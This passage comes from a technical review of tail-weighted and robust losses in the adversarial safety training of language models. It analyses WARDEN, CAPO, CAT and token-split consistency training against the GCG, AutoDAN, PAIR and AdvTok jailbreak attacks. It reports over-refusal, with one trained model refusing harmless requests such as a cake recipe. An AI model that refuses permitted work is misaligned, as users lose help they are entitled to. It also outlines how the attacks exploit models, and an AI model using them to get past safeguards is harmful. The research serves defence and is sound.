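If the mislabelled example is again removed from the batch and f stays at 12.5%, the algorithm still discards one example out of eight, but now it discards the hard example, which is a real failure. The remaining seven have equal losses and so get equal weights, which means the DRO rule has no effect. The hard example gets a weight of zero, whereas plain averaging would have given it one eighth.

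The algorithm uses only the losses, so it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare, serious weakness when both produce the same loss, such as 6.0. A smaller f keeps more of the rare failures but also more of the noise.

Trimming 1% of the examples, as Zhai and colleagues did in several experiments, would remove about 1,630 training images from CelebA, more than the 1,387 images of blond men. This rare group is likely to have many of the highest losses early in training. With early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues' average-loss model labelled only 14% of the worst group's training images correctly. As Zhai and colleagues increased the trimming fraction, worst-group accuracy rose, peaked at a fraction of 0.5% and then fell. They conjecture that about 0.5% of the examples are noise, but the same peak could appear if larger fractions removed too many members of the rare groups.

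Choosing which examples to discard batch by batch adds more errors. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and the algorithm discards the example with the highest loss in each batch of 100. About 37% of batches contain no wrong label, so they lose a correctly labelled example, usually the hardest one. Another 26% contain at least two wrong labels and keep at least one of them. With batches of only eight harmful prompts, as in CAT, any f below 12.5% rounds down to zero examples.

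Software built to find label errors also flags many correct labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran such an algorithm on ten widely used test sets and asked people to check the flagged labels. On average, 51% of them were wrong. They estimate that at least 3.3% of all labels in these sets are wrong, which is enough to matter, but deleting every flagged example would remove almost one correctly labeled example for each mislabeled one.

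Outliers don't need to have high losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Shuyao Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) constructs a case in which trimming by loss removes only good data. The task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the loss is a point's squared distance from the current estimate. The clean points follow a standard normal distribution around zero, so when d is large nearly all of them are about √d from the centre. The outliers are all at a single point, also √d away.

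With d = 10,000 and 10% outliers, the outliers are 100 units from the true centre, and the plain mean of all the data is about 10 units off in their direction. An outlier is then 90 units from the mean and has a loss of 8,100, while a typical clean point has a loss of about 10,100. Discarding the 10% of points with the highest loss therefore removes only clean points, and the mean of the remaining points is about 11 units off, slightly worse than without trimming.

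### Guarantees for contaminated data

Zhai and colleagues did prove a guarantee for DORO. Suppose that f is the share of corrupted data and σ is the root-mean-square loss on clean data. In Shuyao Li and colleagues' restatement, the model that minimises the trimmed CVaR objective has a CVaR on clean data that exceeds the best possible value by at most

$$\frac{4\sigma\sqrt{f}}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the fraction of losses that CVaR averages. For f = 1% and ρ = 25%, this is 1.6σ, which is more than the typical size of the loss itself. The bound tightens faster with f if the loss has bounded higher moments, and Zhai and colleagues showed that no method can improve on this dependence on f under the same assumptions. But the theorem concerns the exact minimiser of the objective. Nobody has proved that the batch algorithm finds it, and the example with the cloud of points shows that it can fail to.

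The 2025 work by Shuyao Li and colleagues offers a stronger guarantee for a narrower problem. An adversary may inspect the training data and replace a fraction f of it with anything at all. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and still comes within a multiple of √f of the best worst-case loss, so the error halves when the share of corrupted data falls by three quarters. The proof assumes

- a linear model, with a convex loss whose slope is bounded;
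- clean inputs whose variance is bounded in every direction;
- a number of examples that grows roughly with the number of input dimensions divided by f.

The theorem also uses a different kind of DRO. Its worst case moves examples instead of reweighting them, with a limit on the average distance moved (the Wasserstein-1 distance). For the losses that the theorem covers, this worst case equals the average loss plus a penalty on large parameters, so every example counts equally. Shuyao Li and colleagues deliberately avoided CVaR and its relatives because those measures increase the influence of extreme data points. The theorem therefore doesn't support tail weighting, and if anything their choice counts against it.

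The algorithm identifies outliers by their position relative to the other data, instead of by their losses. It finds the direction in which the data vary most and reduces the weight of points far out along it. In the cloud example, the variance along the line to the outliers is about 1,000 times the variance in any other direction, so the outliers are easy to detect even though their losses are low.

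None of this covers deep networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) has since extended the theory to one nonconvex case, a single neuron trained with worst-case group weights and arbitrary label noise. It gives an efficient algorithm whose error is provably within a constant factor of the best achievable.

### Wrong labels in safety data

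The simplest outlier in a language model's training data is a harmless prompt labelled harmful, with a refusal as the desired reply. A model that answers the prompt gets a high loss, and reweighting pushes it harder towards refusing, so the labelling error leads to over-refusal.

Mislabelled prompts appear to be common among the apparent failures of safety classifiers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for harm, whose developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which it disagreed with the labels of public benchmarks. They judged the label wrong in 51.5% of these, the model wrong in 45.6%, and the rest controversial. Of the prompts labelled harmful that the model had passed as safe, they judged 77% mislabelled, including paraphrasing exercises, obvious exaggeration and requests for publicly available information. Developers have an interest in blaming the labels, so the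 exact share deserves some caution, but they nearly always faulted the model when it had flagged a prompt labelled safe. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another safety classifier, also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels.

These errors are in test sets, and wrong labels are naturally much more common among a model's failures than among all examples. But tail weighting gives extra weight to exactly those failures. If three quarters of the high-loss "harmful" prompts in a training set were harmless, most of the extra weight would go to teaching the model to refuse harmless prompts.

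Training data have similar problems. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset. They agreed with the original label on 72.5% of the prompts. They judged 12.3% to be harmless but labelled harmful, and 15.2% to be harmful but labelled safe. The second kind of disagreement was more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among others (7.0%), probably because adversarial prompts disguise their purpose. Not every disagreement is an error, since people also disagree with each other about what is harmful.

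Pairs of replies can be wrong in a more damaging way. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a language model to check two datasets in which annotators had marked the better of two replies. The model classified 82% of the preferred replies in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because the annotators had chosen the safer reply, which wasn't necessarily safe. It classified 87% of the rejected replies in HH-RLHF as safe. Only 12% of the pairs remained after filtering for a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one. In at least one of the discarded pairs, the preferred reply helped with an illegal request and the rejected one didn't.

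Suppose one such inverted pair enters a batch of eight under the CAT loss, which is the log-odds of the undesired reply over the desired one. If the model starts out indifferent between the replies on every prompt, all the losses are zero and the weights are equal. Suppose training then makes the model favour the safe reply by 4 in log-odds on every prompt. Leaving aside CAT's thresholds, the seven correct pairs now have losses of −4 and the inverted pair has a loss of +4. With KL weights at τ = 5, the inverted pair's weight rises from 12.5% to 41% as the model gets safer, and all of that weight pushes the model towards the harmful reply. A dataset that uses a stock refusal as every desired reply can't contain inverted pairs, though it can still contain harmless prompts.

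Some developers clean their data without using the loss. *SafeLens* (2026), which concerns harmful video, filters training examples by their estimated influence on the model, and notes that this may also discard some correct ones. *DT-Guard* (2026) keeps doubtful cases. Its developers collected repeated votes on whether content was safe and labeled it "borderline" when the votes split two to one. About 5.5% of their final data has that label. Unlike trimming by loss, such a label would let a developer withhold extra weight from borderline prompts while keeping it on prompts that are difficult for the model but that every annotator judged harmful.

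## A worst-case weighting for language models: WARDEN

WARDEN applies worst-case KL weights to the harmful prompts in a language model's adversarial training. It doesn't trim high losses or check labels, so the only protection against a mislabelled prompt is the limit on how far the weights can differ from equal weights. WARDEN changes only how the losses are combined, so a developer can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing how those methods generate attacks.

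The idea has a precedent in work on classifiers. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* used DRO to derive the weights, on the grounds that earlier schemes relied on heuristics or geometric intuition. Zhang and colleagues applied the approach to language models and reported that it more than halved attack success in one case. That gain is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because two runs with almost the same weighting gave very different results.

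### The objective and its dual

Let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be the per-sample adversarial losses, u the equal weights 1/n, and q any other set of weights. WARDEN solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q:\ \mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\le\varepsilon}\ \left\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\right\}$$

Without the last term, this is the KL version of DRO from earlier. The penalty κ discourages uneven weights even when they are inside the radius ε.

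To get rid of the inner maximum, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the radius limit. For a given λ, the worst weights then maximise

$$\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i-(\lambda+\kappa)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)+\lambda\varepsilon$$

The solution is again a set of weights proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/τ), with a temperature of τ = λ + κ. Substituting these weights back in leaves a problem in one variable:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \left\{\lambda\varepsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)\right\}$$

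This is the dual, and apart from the λε term it is the tilted loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that the dual's minimum equals the original maximum for any positive ε and κ. The proof relies on a standard condition, which equal weights satisfy because their divergence is zero, which is strictly below the limit. They also derive a version for other divergences, with a second variable to minimise over, but test only KL.

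For the batch of eight with seven losses of 0.2 and one of 3.0, with ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, the dual reaches its minimum of 1.01 at λ ≈ 2.5. Calculating the value directly gives the same result. The hard example gets a weight of 0.29, which raises the expected loss from the plain average of 0.55 to 1.02, and subtracting the penalty of 0.01 gives 1.01.

### How the solver picks the temperature

The best λ has a simple interpretation. The derivative of the dual with respect to λ is

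$$\varepsilon+\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i$$

where the qᵢ are the weights at the current temperature. From the formula for those weights, log(n qᵢ) equals ℓᵢ/τ minus the logarithm in the middle term. Averaging log(n qᵢ) with weights qᵢ gives the KL divergence, so the last two terms together are just its negative, and the derivative is

$$\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)$$

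If the divergence of the current weights is below the permitted ε, the dual's derivative in λ is positive, so lowering λ reduces the dual and makes the weights sharper. If the divergence is above ε, λ has to rise. The dual is smallest at the temperature λ where the divergence equals ε.

The solver first checks the derivative at λ = 0. If it isn't negative, the losses are so similar that the divergence stays within the radius even at the lowest temperature, κ, and the solver keeps λ = 0. Otherwise it raises an upper limit until the derivative turns positive and then repeatedly halves the interval. In the batch of eight, the hard example takes nearly all the weight at λ = 0, so the divergence is 2.08 and the derivative is −1.98. At λ = 5 the hard example's weight is 0.20, the divergence is 0.02 and the derivative is +0.08. Halving the interval between 0 and 5 soon leads to λ = 2.5.

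A positive κ also prevents division by zero at λ = 0. Apart from this floor on the temperature, the solved version of WARDEN is a fixed-radius weighting.

### One training step

Each step of WARDEN

1. draws a batch of harmful prompts, plus ordinary conversations if the base method uses them;
2. runs the base method's attack on the harmful prompts and computes their losses;
3. updates λ;
4. puts the losses and λ into the dual formula, adds any utility loss, and takes a gradient step on the model.

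The utility loss remains a plain average. Step 3 works on a short list of numbers, so it adds almost no computing time.

Batch size matters because a single hard prompt can gain more weight, relative to its equal share, in a larger batch. With ε = 0.1, one prompt can get at most 29% of the weight among CAT's eight harmful prompts, or 2.3 times its equal share. Among CAPO's 64, it can get at most 9.7%, or about six times its equal share. The shape of the losses suggested that reweighting would help CAT more than CAPO, but the batch sizes favour CAPO.

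Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of setting λ: keeping it fixed, learning it by gradient descent along with the model, and solving for it at every step. The last two are their main methods.

### The learned λ barely moves

The learned version starts at λ = 5 and subtracts the derivative times a learning rate η at each step:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \lambda-\eta\,\big(\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(q\|u)\big)$$

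For CAPO on Mistral-7B, η was 0.001 and ε was 0.1. The divergence is never negative, so one step can lower λ by at most 0.0001. Over the 360 steps of the CAPO recipe of Xhonneux and colleagues, λ could fall from 5 to 4.96. It could rise by up to 1.5, but only if one prompt received nearly all the weight in every batch. Even with an optimiser that moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small the gradient, λ would only fall to about 4.6.

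In the batch of eight, the learned version would need more than 30,000 steps to move λ from 5 to the solution of 2.5. For CAT, Zhang and colleagues used learning rates of 0.0001 or 0.00001, so λ could change even less.

The "learned" version is therefore very close to KL weighting at a fixed temperature of just over 5. The radius ε affects the learned version only through the update to λ, so it hardly mattered in these runs, even though it ranged from 0.05 to 0.8.

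### High losses from too much refusal

Written out for a desired reply y and an undesired reply ŷ, with p₀ for the frozen original model, CAPO's loss is

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad \ell=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

(Both Xhonneux and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the square, which would reward the model for missing the target. It looks like a leftover from a related loss in which the sign is correct.)

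At β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so a prompt with h = −3 and a prompt with h = 7 both have a loss of 25, and WARDEN gives them the same extra weight. On the first prompt, the attack has cut the odds of a refusal to a twentieth of their original value. On the second, the odds are about 1,100 times their original value, and the extra weight teaches the model to refuse less firmly.

Extra weight on the first kind of prompt can also strengthen refusal on easy prompts. Suppose, crudely, that training can only shift h by the same amount on every prompt, and that one prompt in a batch of eight is always 8 below the other seven. Plain averaging makes the mean of h equal to 2, with the easy prompts at 3 and the hard one at −5. WARDEN with a radius of 0.1 makes the weighted mean equal to 2, which puts the easy prompts at 4.35 and the hard one at −3.65. The odds of refusal on the easy prompts are then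 nearly 80 times their original value, compared with 20 times under plain averaging. CAPO trains on no harmless requests, so nothing directly stops this stronger refusal from spreading to them.

In this toy case, a developer could get the same model from plain averaging by raising the target from 2 to 3.35. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a higher target (a smaller β) makes CAPO models more robust and less useful. A fair test of WARDEN would therefore compare it with plain CAPO at several targets, just as the image methods needed a comparison with a stronger TRADES penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept the base method's settings unchanged, which isolates the change in weighting but doesn't show whether a simpler change would work as well.

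### Four models and forty requests

Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all of which date from 2023 or 2024. They tested them on 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in four ways:

- the bare request;
- jailbreaks written by people;
- AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm;
- GCG, a search for a suffix that makes the model comply.

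The table gives the average attack success rate over the four and the percentage of the 40 requests in the Harmless test that each model answered. "Base" is the method without WARDEN. Zhang and colleagues retrained the base models for CAT and CAPO, and used a publicly released one for MixAT.

| Model and method | Attack success: base | Learned λ | Solved λ | Harmless answered: base | Learned λ | Solved λ |
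|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.50 | 3.88 | 6.25 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 19.75 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.00 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 38.63 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.63 | 7.75 | 6.50 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
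| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25 | 0 | 4.50 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.13 | 1.25 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

Attack success fell in every row except Llama-2 with CAPO, where it was already zero. This consistency is some evidence that the weighting helps, since a weighting with no effect would probably have produced some increases too. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned ε and κ separately for each model and method, and picking the best of several trained models tends to lower the attack success rate even when the settings make no difference. Their use of separate validation data for tuning doesn't remove this problem, because a model that happened to train well will do well on both the validation and test data.

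Each request counts for 2.5 points on each attack, so several of the gains amount to only a few requests. The improvement over MixAT on Zephyr-7B is two fewer successful attacks out of 160. On Llama-3-8B, MixAT's improvement comes entirely from GCG, which succeeded on five requests before and two after. The figures for human-written jailbreaks may not be comparable across models. They are all multiples of 2.5 for the undefended, CAT and MixAT models but multiples of 0.5 for CAPO and WARDEN, as would happen with five jailbreaks per request. This probably has little effect on the averages.

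### CAPO's large gain and its weak baseline

The largest improvement is on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where solving for λ cut average attack success from 44.12% to 20.63%. Attack success fell on all four tests. With no attack, 13 of the 40 requests succeeded instead of 27, and with GCG, 11 succeeded instead of 22. Differences of this size are hard to explain by the choice of requests.

But a model that complies with 27 of 40 undisguised harmful requests, compared with 32 for the undefended model, has learned very little from its safety training. CAT without reweighting complied with only one, and its average attack success of 10% was half that of the improved CAPO. On Zephyr-7B, plain CAT was also safer than CAPO with WARDEN, and it answered far more harmless requests. A developer choosing among these models would take CAT, with or without WARDEN.

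The CAPO baseline may have been badly configured. In the original experiments by Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO often did better than CAT, and no attack in their main comparison succeeded against their Phi-3 model. They published full CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3. For Mistral-7B, their paper has a placeholder "X" instead of a value for β.

The Mistral result also fits poorly with the case for WARDEN, which is that averaging neglects rare high-loss examples. If the training batches resembled the test, failures in them were not rare. Suppose 28 of CAPO's 64 prompts share one high loss and the other 36 share a low one. A radius of 0.1 raises the combined weight of the 28 from 44% to 66%, so each of them counts only one and a half times as much as before. Such a mild change seems unlikely to have halved attack success by itself. A general push towards refusal, like the one in the toy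 example, seems at least as likely an explanation as better coverage of rare high-loss examples.

### The effect on harmless requests

On Zephyr-7B, solving for λ cut CAPO's average attack success from 22.62% to 12.13%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. It refused 21 of the 40 requests in the test, which includes "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The learned version answered 55% and reduced attack success by only 3 points. MMLU exam scores fell only slightly, from 58.2% to 56.5%. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3-8B but not the larger drop on Zephyr-7B.

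Llama-2-7B with CAPO showed the opposite effect. Its attack success rate was already zero, and with WARDEN it answered 97.5% of harmless requests instead of 85%. CAPO's symmetrical loss might explain this. On a model that already refuses firmly, many of the highest losses could come from prompts on which the model has overshot the target, and extra weight on those would soften the refusals. On Zephyr-7B, more of the high losses would come from prompts on which the model was still unsafe. Nobody has checked which kind of prompt received the extra weight on either model, although recording the sign of h − 1/(2β) during training would show this.

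On Llama-3-8B, all four attacks had a 0% success rate against CAT with a learned λ, but the model answered only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the retrained plain CAT baseline. The weighting may not be the cause, because plain CAT's results also ranged from 65% to 100% depending on who trained it. Dékány and colleagues got 65% when they retrained it on the same model, and the publicly released CAT model answered 85% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

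The Harmless test is also fairly easy. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed. The models answered between 95% and 97.5% of the Harmless requests, but only between 63% and 88% of the XSTest prompts, which are harmless but look more like harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues did not use XSTest, so a model that scores 95% or 100% in the table could still refuse many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

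### Attacks outside the average

Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR or the other attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request, which are the attacks CAT handles worst. *MixAT* reports results for a publicly released CAT version of Zephyr-7B under seven tests. The four kinds of attack that Zhang and colleagues used had success rates between 2.5% and 5%, but three rewriting attacks each had a success rate of at least 40%. The CAT baselines in the table therefore look closer to perfect than they are, and the table can't show whether WARDEN helps against rewriting attacks. Zhang and colleagues also don't report an "at least one" success rate.

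Comparisons with other papers help little. On the undefended Llama-3-8B, the same four kinds of attack succeeded 44% of the time on average in *MixAT* but 5% in Zhang and colleagues' test, although both used 40 HarmBench requests. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that CAT cut GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 42.5% to 5%, but Zhang and colleagues measured 32.5% without CAT and 30% for a released CAT model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) attributes disagreements like these to details that papers often leave out, such as the chat template (the formatting around each message) and the model's numerical precision.

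### The ablations and the variation between runs

Zhang and colleagues studied WARDEN's settings on Mistral-7B with CAPO, first varying the radius for the solved version. Attack success was lowest at a radius of about 0.1 and rose again at larger values, while the utility scores stayed fairly stable. They attribute the rise to a large radius concentrating training on too few examples. This is plausible, since with a radius of 0.5 a single prompt could receive a quarter of the weight in a batch of 64, and that prompt could be mislabelled.

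They then compared the three treatments of λ. Average attack success was

- 53.6% with λ fixed at 5;
- 36.9% with λ learned from a starting value of 5;
- 20.6% with λ solved at each step.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adapting λ to each batch matters a great deal. But the learned λ can't have moved far from 5, so the first two runs should have had almost the same weights. The gap of 17 points between them needs another explanation, and the obvious one is that two runs with nearly the same settings can differ by that much. (An unreported difference in the set-up could also produce it.)

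Fixing λ at 5 also made the model 9 points worse than plain CAPO, which had a success rate of 44.12%. This is just as odd, because the weights at that temperature should be close to equal for most of training. The training record supports this expectation. In the solved version, λ fell quickly to small values, where the divergence was 0.1. The divergence is roughly proportional to one over the square of the temperature, so if the solved temperature was about 1, a temperature of 5 would give a divergence of about 0.004, and a typical prompt's weight would differ from the average by only 9%. The weights may have been less even early in training, when losses vary more.

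On this reading, three runs with similar weighting scored 36.9%, 44.1% and 53.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. The solved version's 20.6% is 24 points below their mean, or nearly three standard deviations, so it probably reflects a real improvement. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the true gain could easily be half or one and a half times the reported 23.5 points. With the same spread, the luckiest of five equally good models would on average score about 10 points below the mean, which is enough to make one radius look best when all are equally good. The smaller differences in the main table are even harder to interpret, although runs may vary less when success rates are close to zero.

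Dékány and colleagues ran their attacks three times against the same Zephyr-7B models. Against the CAT model, PAIR succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests, while AutoDAN succeeded on 2.5% every time and GCG on between 5% and 7.5%. They found that results vary most for models of middling robustness and least for very safe or very unsafe ones. CAPO on Mistral-7B clearly has middling robustness. Training also adds variation, but GCG's success rate ranged only from 7.5% to 12.5% when they retrained MixAT with three seeds.

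Zhang and colleagues report one number for each setting, without repeated seeds or error bars. *The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies randomness in jailbreak tests, cites findings by Fraser and colleagues that safety scores after fine-tuning vary a surprising amount with trivial changes in procedure, and that several runs are necessary despite the cost.

That much computation would have been manageable here. Dékány and colleagues estimate that GCG takes six days on one GPU to attack 240 requests, so 40 requests should take about a day. Running two more seeds each for plain CAPO and solved WARDEN on Mistral-7B would take about four GPU-days of GCG, or roughly 100 GPU-hours, plus the training and the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues' experiments used at least 1,162 GPU-hours in total.

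The WARDEN paper acknowledges that it tested only a small set of requests and no larger models, and that the method adds settings a developer has to choose carefully. It also notes that giving more weight to hard prompts in the training set does not guarantee protection against attacks that differ substantially from those prompts.

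## Four tail-weighted losses compared at equal strength

WARDEN's experiments used only KL weights, so they can't show whether another rule would have worked better. Wolf and colleagues compared four rules on the same model and data, with each set to concentrate its weights to the same degree. They also compared equal weights with training on only the largest quarter of the losses. Both experiments concern an unusual attack that changes only how a harmful request is divided into tokens, not its text.

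### The same text in different tokens

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary also contains shorter pieces that can spell the same characters. "River" is usually one token, for example, but "riv" followed by "er" also spells it. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text, and the unusual ones almost never appear in training.

Wolf and colleagues tested 200 harmful requests on the open model OLMo-2-7B. With the usual split of the text into tokens, the model gave no unsafe answers. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it answered unsafely in 22.8% of attempts. The AdvTok attack, which searches for splits that make a harmful answer more likely, succeeded on 40% of the requests. The attacker has to control the tokens directly, which is possible with downloadable models and with online interfaces that accept tokens instead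 of text.

The model still encodes what the request is about when this happens. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's internal activations. It detected every harmful request in the usual split, 60% in random splits and 32% in AdvTok's splits. A second classifier, which identified the topic of the request, did no worse on AdvTok's splits than on random ones with as many added tokens (59% against 57%). When the researchers added the activation pattern associated with refusal back into the model, it refused 79% of the attacked requests it had previously answered. The unusual split apparently weakened the signal that triggers refusal but left the ability to refuse intact.

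### Training for consistency

The remedy is to train the model to behave on unusual splits as it already does on the usual one. For each training prompt, the algorithm

1. gives the usual split to a frozen copy of the original model, which writes a reply of up to 128 tokens;
2. draws eight other splits at random, with 3.6 times as many tokens on average;
3. gives each split to the model in training, followed by the same reply, and measures how far its next-token probabilities are from the frozen copy's;
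4. trains on the two splits with the largest divergence, together with the usual split.

If d₀ is the divergence on the usual split and d₁ to d₈ are the others, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(d_0+\text{the two largest of } d_1,\ldots,d_8\right)$$

The d₀ term keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting. The training set has to include harmful prompts, though they don't need to be labelled as harmful. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced AdvTok's success rate only from 40% to 31.5%.

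This design largely avoids noisy labels. All eight splits spell the same text, so the correct behaviour is the same for each, and a high loss on one split can't come from a wrong label specific to it. The frozen copy could write a bad reply, but that reply would be equally bad for all eight.

### Weighting within a prompt

The weighting applies only among the eight splits of each prompt, and every prompt keeps the same total weight in the objective. In the min-max formula for adversarial training, this changes the inner step to average over the worst quarter of a set of random alterations instead of searching for the single worst one. The outer average over examples is unchanged.

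The experiments therefore test how sharply to weight different alterations of the same input, not whether plain averaging neglects a rare type of request on which the model does badly in every split. Consistency training could even preserve such a failure. If the original model answers an unaltered harmful request, the frozen copy's harmful reply becomes the target for every other split.

Another experiment in the study suggests that extra splits are a poor substitute for extra prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model, training on the full set of prompts reduced AdvTok's success rate to 2.2% of sampled replies. With an eighth of the prompts, the rate was 6.0%. When the researchers made up for the missing prompts by drawing 64 splits of each remaining one instead of eight, it rose to 20.6%. (The version with 64 splits also gave less weight to the usual split, which may explain part of the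 rise.)

### Equal weights against the worst two

On OLMo-2-7B, Wolf and colleagues tested whether choosing the worst two splits helps. Training on all nine splits with equal weights reduced AdvTok's success rate from 40% to 2.0%. Training on the worst two and the usual split gave 1.0%, 3.0% and 2.0% with three random seeds. They repeated the comparison with a cross-entropy loss, which scores only the token that the frozen copy wrote. The success rate was 4.5% with equal weights and 3.0% with the worst two. When the models sampled their replies at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the two cross-entropy rates were 7.2% and 7.3%. The researchers conclude that choosing the worst two splits had no detectable effect on robustness.

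That is a fair reading, but the test had little room to detect an effect. A success rate of 2.0% is four requests out of 200, so a rule that halved the remaining failures would be hard to distinguish from luck. The failures were also common already. If random splits succeed 22.8% of the time, a sample of eight contains nearly two unsafe splits on average, and a plain average gives those plenty of weight.

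The two versions also give the usual split different shares of the total weight, a ninth under equal weights and a third with the worst two. The heavier weight on ordinary behaviour could therefore mask an effect of the selection by having the opposite effect.

The clearest benefit of the selection was that it cut the backward passes per prompt from nine to three, although the model still has to process all eight random splits to rank them. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, total computation falls by a little over a third. A developer could save more by drawing only two random splits and skipping the ranking. That might work just as well if the ranking has no effect, but the researchers report no such run.

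Selecting the worst two splits may also weaken mathematical ability. With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 6.4 points with this selection but by only 1.5 points with equal weights. The heavier weight on the usual split should, if anything, have protected this ability. The two versions barely differed on two other benchmarks or in the share of safe XSTest prompts they refused (8.5% and 8.1%). Each version was run only once, so the difference in mathematics could be due to chance.

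### Setting four rules to the same strength

In the second comparison, Wolf and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with four of the weighting rules whose formulas appeared earlier:

- top-k CVaR, which gives half the weight to each of the two highest losses;
- Rockafellar–Uryasev (RU) CVaR, the equivalent form with a threshold, where splits count only if their loss is above it;
- exponential weights, as in WARDEN;
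- chi-square weights, which are proportional to a loss's distance above a threshold.

A rule's strength can matter more than its shape, as the earlier table of weights showed. The researchers therefore matched how concentrated the weights were, using twice the chi-square divergence defined earlier as the measure. For eight weights, this is 8 times the sum of their squares, minus 1. It is 0 for equal weights, 3 for top-k's two weights of 0.5 and six of zero, and 7 when all the weight is on one split. For each prompt, the researchers solved for the temperature or threshold that made this number exactly 3.

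The table shows how much the rules' weights still differ when the eight losses are evenly spaced, such as the integers from 1 to 8.

| Rule | Highest loss | Second | Third | Fourth | Other four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k CVaR | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Chi-square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The size of the gaps between losses makes no difference, so losses of 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.08 would get the same weights. All three rules give the two hardest splits at least 89% of the weight. Exponential and chi-square weights also require nine backward passes per prompt in the researchers' implementation, although many of the chi-square passes have zero weight.

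RU CVaR is missing from the table because its weights also depend on other prompts. It keeps one threshold throughout training and adjusts it after each step, raising it if more than a quarter of the splits have losses above it and lowering it if fewer do. On average, two splits per prompt receive weight, but a prompt whose splits have very uneven losses can have more than two, and one whose splits have nearly equal losses can have none. This shifts some weight toward the prompts on which the model is least consistent.

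The researchers limited this shift by subtracting each prompt's mean loss before applying the threshold. They note that the rule would otherwise select whole prompts instead of the worst splits of each prompt. The version without the subtraction would have been closer to WARDEN and an interesting fifth rule to compare.

### Why top-k CVaR is biased

The researchers give a theoretical reason to prefer the RU form. Like CVaR on a small batch, top-k on eight splits underestimates the tail loss, because it uses the same splits to set where the tail begins and to measure the losses in it. If the losses on all possible splits of a prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst quarter has an average of 0.875, but the two highest of eight random draws average only 0.833.

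Levy and colleagues trace the bias to the minimisation over the threshold c in the CVaR formula. Each small sample has its own best c, which gives the lowest value for that sample. The average of these separate minimums can't be higher than the average value with a single c shared by all the samples, and is usually lower. RU CVaR avoids this bias as long as its threshold stays fixed, because the threshold doesn't come from the splits being evaluated.

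However, the proof by Levy and colleagues also covers exponential and chi-square weights, so bias is a poor explanation for any advantage these weights have over top-k. In their experiments, Levy and colleagues found that bias was small above a batch size of 10, except with a chi-square rule that had a fixed divergence limit, the kind Wolf and colleagues used.

### Results on Llama-3.2-3B

The table gives the main results in percent. Training used only random splits, so the suffix search, character edits and jailbreak wrappers (text placed around the harmful request) test whether the protection extends to other attacks. The attack and refusal figures are for replies generated by always taking the most likely token.

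| Measure | Untrained | Top-k CVaR | RU CVaR | Exponential | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTok success | 32.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffix search success | 41.0 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 22.0 |
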